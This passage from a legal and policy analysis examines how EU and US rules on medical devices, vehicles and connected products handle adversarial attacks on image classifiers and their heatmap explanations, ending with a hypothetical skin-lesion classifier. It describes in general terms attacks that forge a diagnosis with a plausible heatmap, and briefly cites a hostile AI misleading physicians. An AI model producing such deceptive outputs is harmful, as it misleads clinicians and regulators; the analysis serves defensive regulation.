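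The Commission could also narrow the requirements before they apply. Under the Omnibus, it must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit parts of the Act because product law already gives equivalent protection. These parts include the articles on transparency, oversight and cybersecurity, but the overall level of protection must not fall.

In December 2025, the Commission went further in a separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I. As the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains, they would remain within the Act's scope but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules later. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 not to make this change in the Omnibus. But in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor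 Wessing expects the revision of the device regulations to settle the overlap. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council also has to agree, so a manufacturer planning a launch in 2028 can't yet be sure that Article 15 will apply.

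Until then, the medical device regulations apply on their own. They require manufacturers to manage information security risks and to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. These requirements could cover a heatmap if the manufacturer presents it as part of the device's intended purpose.

### Medical devices in the United States

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of new connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show that their processes provide reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. These requirements would help against an intruder who replaces a classifier or edits its results, but they don't mention explanations.

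The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific about attacks on models. It lists threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to make the model err. As with Article 15, a combined attack fits the description of model evasion because it produces a false label, while an explanation-only attack fits it poorly. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers usually follow it because the FDA reviews their products.

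Another FDA document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives explanations a more direct legal role. It interprets Congress's 2016 decision that some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device. One condition for this exclusion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't rely primarily on the software. Another condition rules out software that analyses medical images, so an image classifier remains a device however well it explains its label.

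For software that works from patient records, however, a reviewable explanation can help keep a product outside device regulation, and therefore outside the FDA's cybersecurity review. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers make the explanation reviewable by giving the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain description of how they built and validated the algorithm. This information could help a clinician judge a recommendation when nobody has tampered with the software or its inputs, but it wouldn't reveal tampering.

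The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued the first revision without seeking public comment and that it doesn't specifically mention AI. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA considers that a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is time-critical, though it doesn't define "time-critical". The same concern applies to heatmaps in emergency care, where a doctor may only glance at them.

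### Vehicles

The AI Act lists vehicle law in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to a car's traffic-sign classifier. The European Parliament and Council expect vehicle law to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", but give no date.

For now, the main security rule is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and approval for each vehicle type. It must assess risks, monitor for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks.

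Whether the regulation covers a printed pattern beside the road is debatable. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components. The pattern doesn't touch any component, but it is meant to change what the car's software does. If the regulation does cover such attacks, the mistaken conclusion in the crash review described earlier would also lead the manufacturer to leave an attack unreported. The regulation requires a forensic capability but doesn't require the forensic tools to resist deception.

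The rules for automated driving mainly cover whether the vehicle drives safely and what it records. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to log events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. Neither regulation expressly requires the car to record why it classified a road sign as it did, so neither sets a standard for that explanation.

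The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the federal regulator.

### Connected products

A home camera that only distinguishes people from pets is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III doesn't list this use, and the Omnibus clarified that a third-party assessment doesn't make a product high-risk if the assessment covers only issues such as radio interference. A camera that recognises particular people might be treated differently.

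The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to ensure that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Security cameras are on a list of important products that face stricter assessment.

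These requirements would have helped with some of the problems that HiddenLayer found in Wyze cameras, such as the flaw that returned in a later model. The Act also requires products to protect data, commands and programs from unauthorised manipulation. This requirement would cover an intruder who edits the camera's settings or replaces a heatmap being sent to the owner's phone. It applies poorly to a burglar who holds up a printed picture, because the camera records the scene accurately and nobody has tampered with the data.

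If a high-risk connected product meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A manufacturer could therefore meet those requirements by following rules that don't mention adversarial examples or heatmaps by name. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars covered by their own regulations, so they can't use this route.

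### A skin-lesion classifier with a heatmap

Suppose a company launches a skin-lesion classifier in the EU and the United States in September 2028. The classifier labels each photograph "benign" or "melanoma" and shows a Grad-CAM heatmap beside the label. The table applies if the current EU dates hold and medical devices stay in Section A.

| | Diagnosis | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The company must test | Accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, resistance to adversarial examples | Any medical claim it makes for the heatmap, but not expressly under attack |
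| It must document | Test results, known limits and security measures | What the heatmap can explain and how to interpret it, where applicable |
| It must report | Serious harm linked to a wrong diagnosis | The same, if a false heatmap contributed |
| It can decide | How strong the test attacks are and what counts as a pass | Whether to show a heatmap, which explainer to use and whether to attack it |

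A hypothetical example shows what this leaves out. The company runs a combined attack on 1,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly. The attack changes the label on 100, and on 80 of those the heatmap still covers the lesion. The company then runs an explanation-only attack, which moves the heatmap off the lesion on 600 photographs without changing any labels.

The company can truthfully say that the classifier kept its label on 90% of attacked photographs. No rule expressly requires it to publish the other two figures, although a dermatologist would want to know them. The 80 photographs show that the heatmap would rarely have warned of a false diagnosis, and the 600 show that an attacker could often discredit a correct one.

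The company might still have to disclose them under a more general duty in Article 13, which requires instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may put health at risk, including foreseeable misuse. Researchers have been publishing attacks on heatmaps since 2017, so a company that encourages doctors to rely on heatmaps would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. This is probably the best current legal argument for testing heatmaps against attacks. However, it depends on how a regulator or court interprets the article's broad wording, and the company could reply that an attack is a crime rather than misuse.

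Reporting is also likely to fail in practice. Manufacturers generally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it in the EU and 30 days in the United States, but a missed melanoma may not be discovered for years. To recognise an attack, the company would also need the exact image the classifier received. The AI Act requires automatic logs but doesn't expressly require a device like this to keep the image.

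### The dispute over mandatory explanations

Consumer groups want stronger rights to an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without an explanation, people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions and companies escape proper scrutiny. Its examples include credit, insurance, jobs and housing, where an explanation gives the person something to check. Someone refused a loan because of an unpaid debt, for instance, can show that they paid it.

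The objection is that an explanation can reassure people without protecting them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. Forged heatmaps, which he wasn't discussing, make this problem worse. A law that required every diagnostic classifier to show a heatmap would give doctors another reason to trust the label, even though an attacker can produce both the label and the heatmap. The experiment in which a hostile AI misled specialist physicians suggests that many doctors wouldn't notice. Regulators could make the same mistake if they accepted sensible heatmaps as evidence of a sound model, since a supplier can train a model to produce them.

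This objection is much stronger for heatmaps than for the explanations BEUC wants, because a patient can't check a coloured patch against anything they know. But the objection isn't a reason to ban heatmaps, which can help doctors catch ordinary mistakes.

A narrower rule would largely address both concerns. The law could let manufacturers omit heatmaps, but require them to test any heatmap they offer as a check on the diagnosis against the same attacks as the label, and to report both results in the instructions. Some manufacturers might then avoid the test by dropping the heatmap or describing it as merely illustrative. That would be a loss where the heatmap helps doctors, although doctors who know that a heatmap is only illustrative are less likely to treat it as evidence.

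The EU might not need to amend the AI Act to introduce a test of whether a heatmap reveals a false label. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The standards for high-risk systems are also late, so standards bodies could still add the test.
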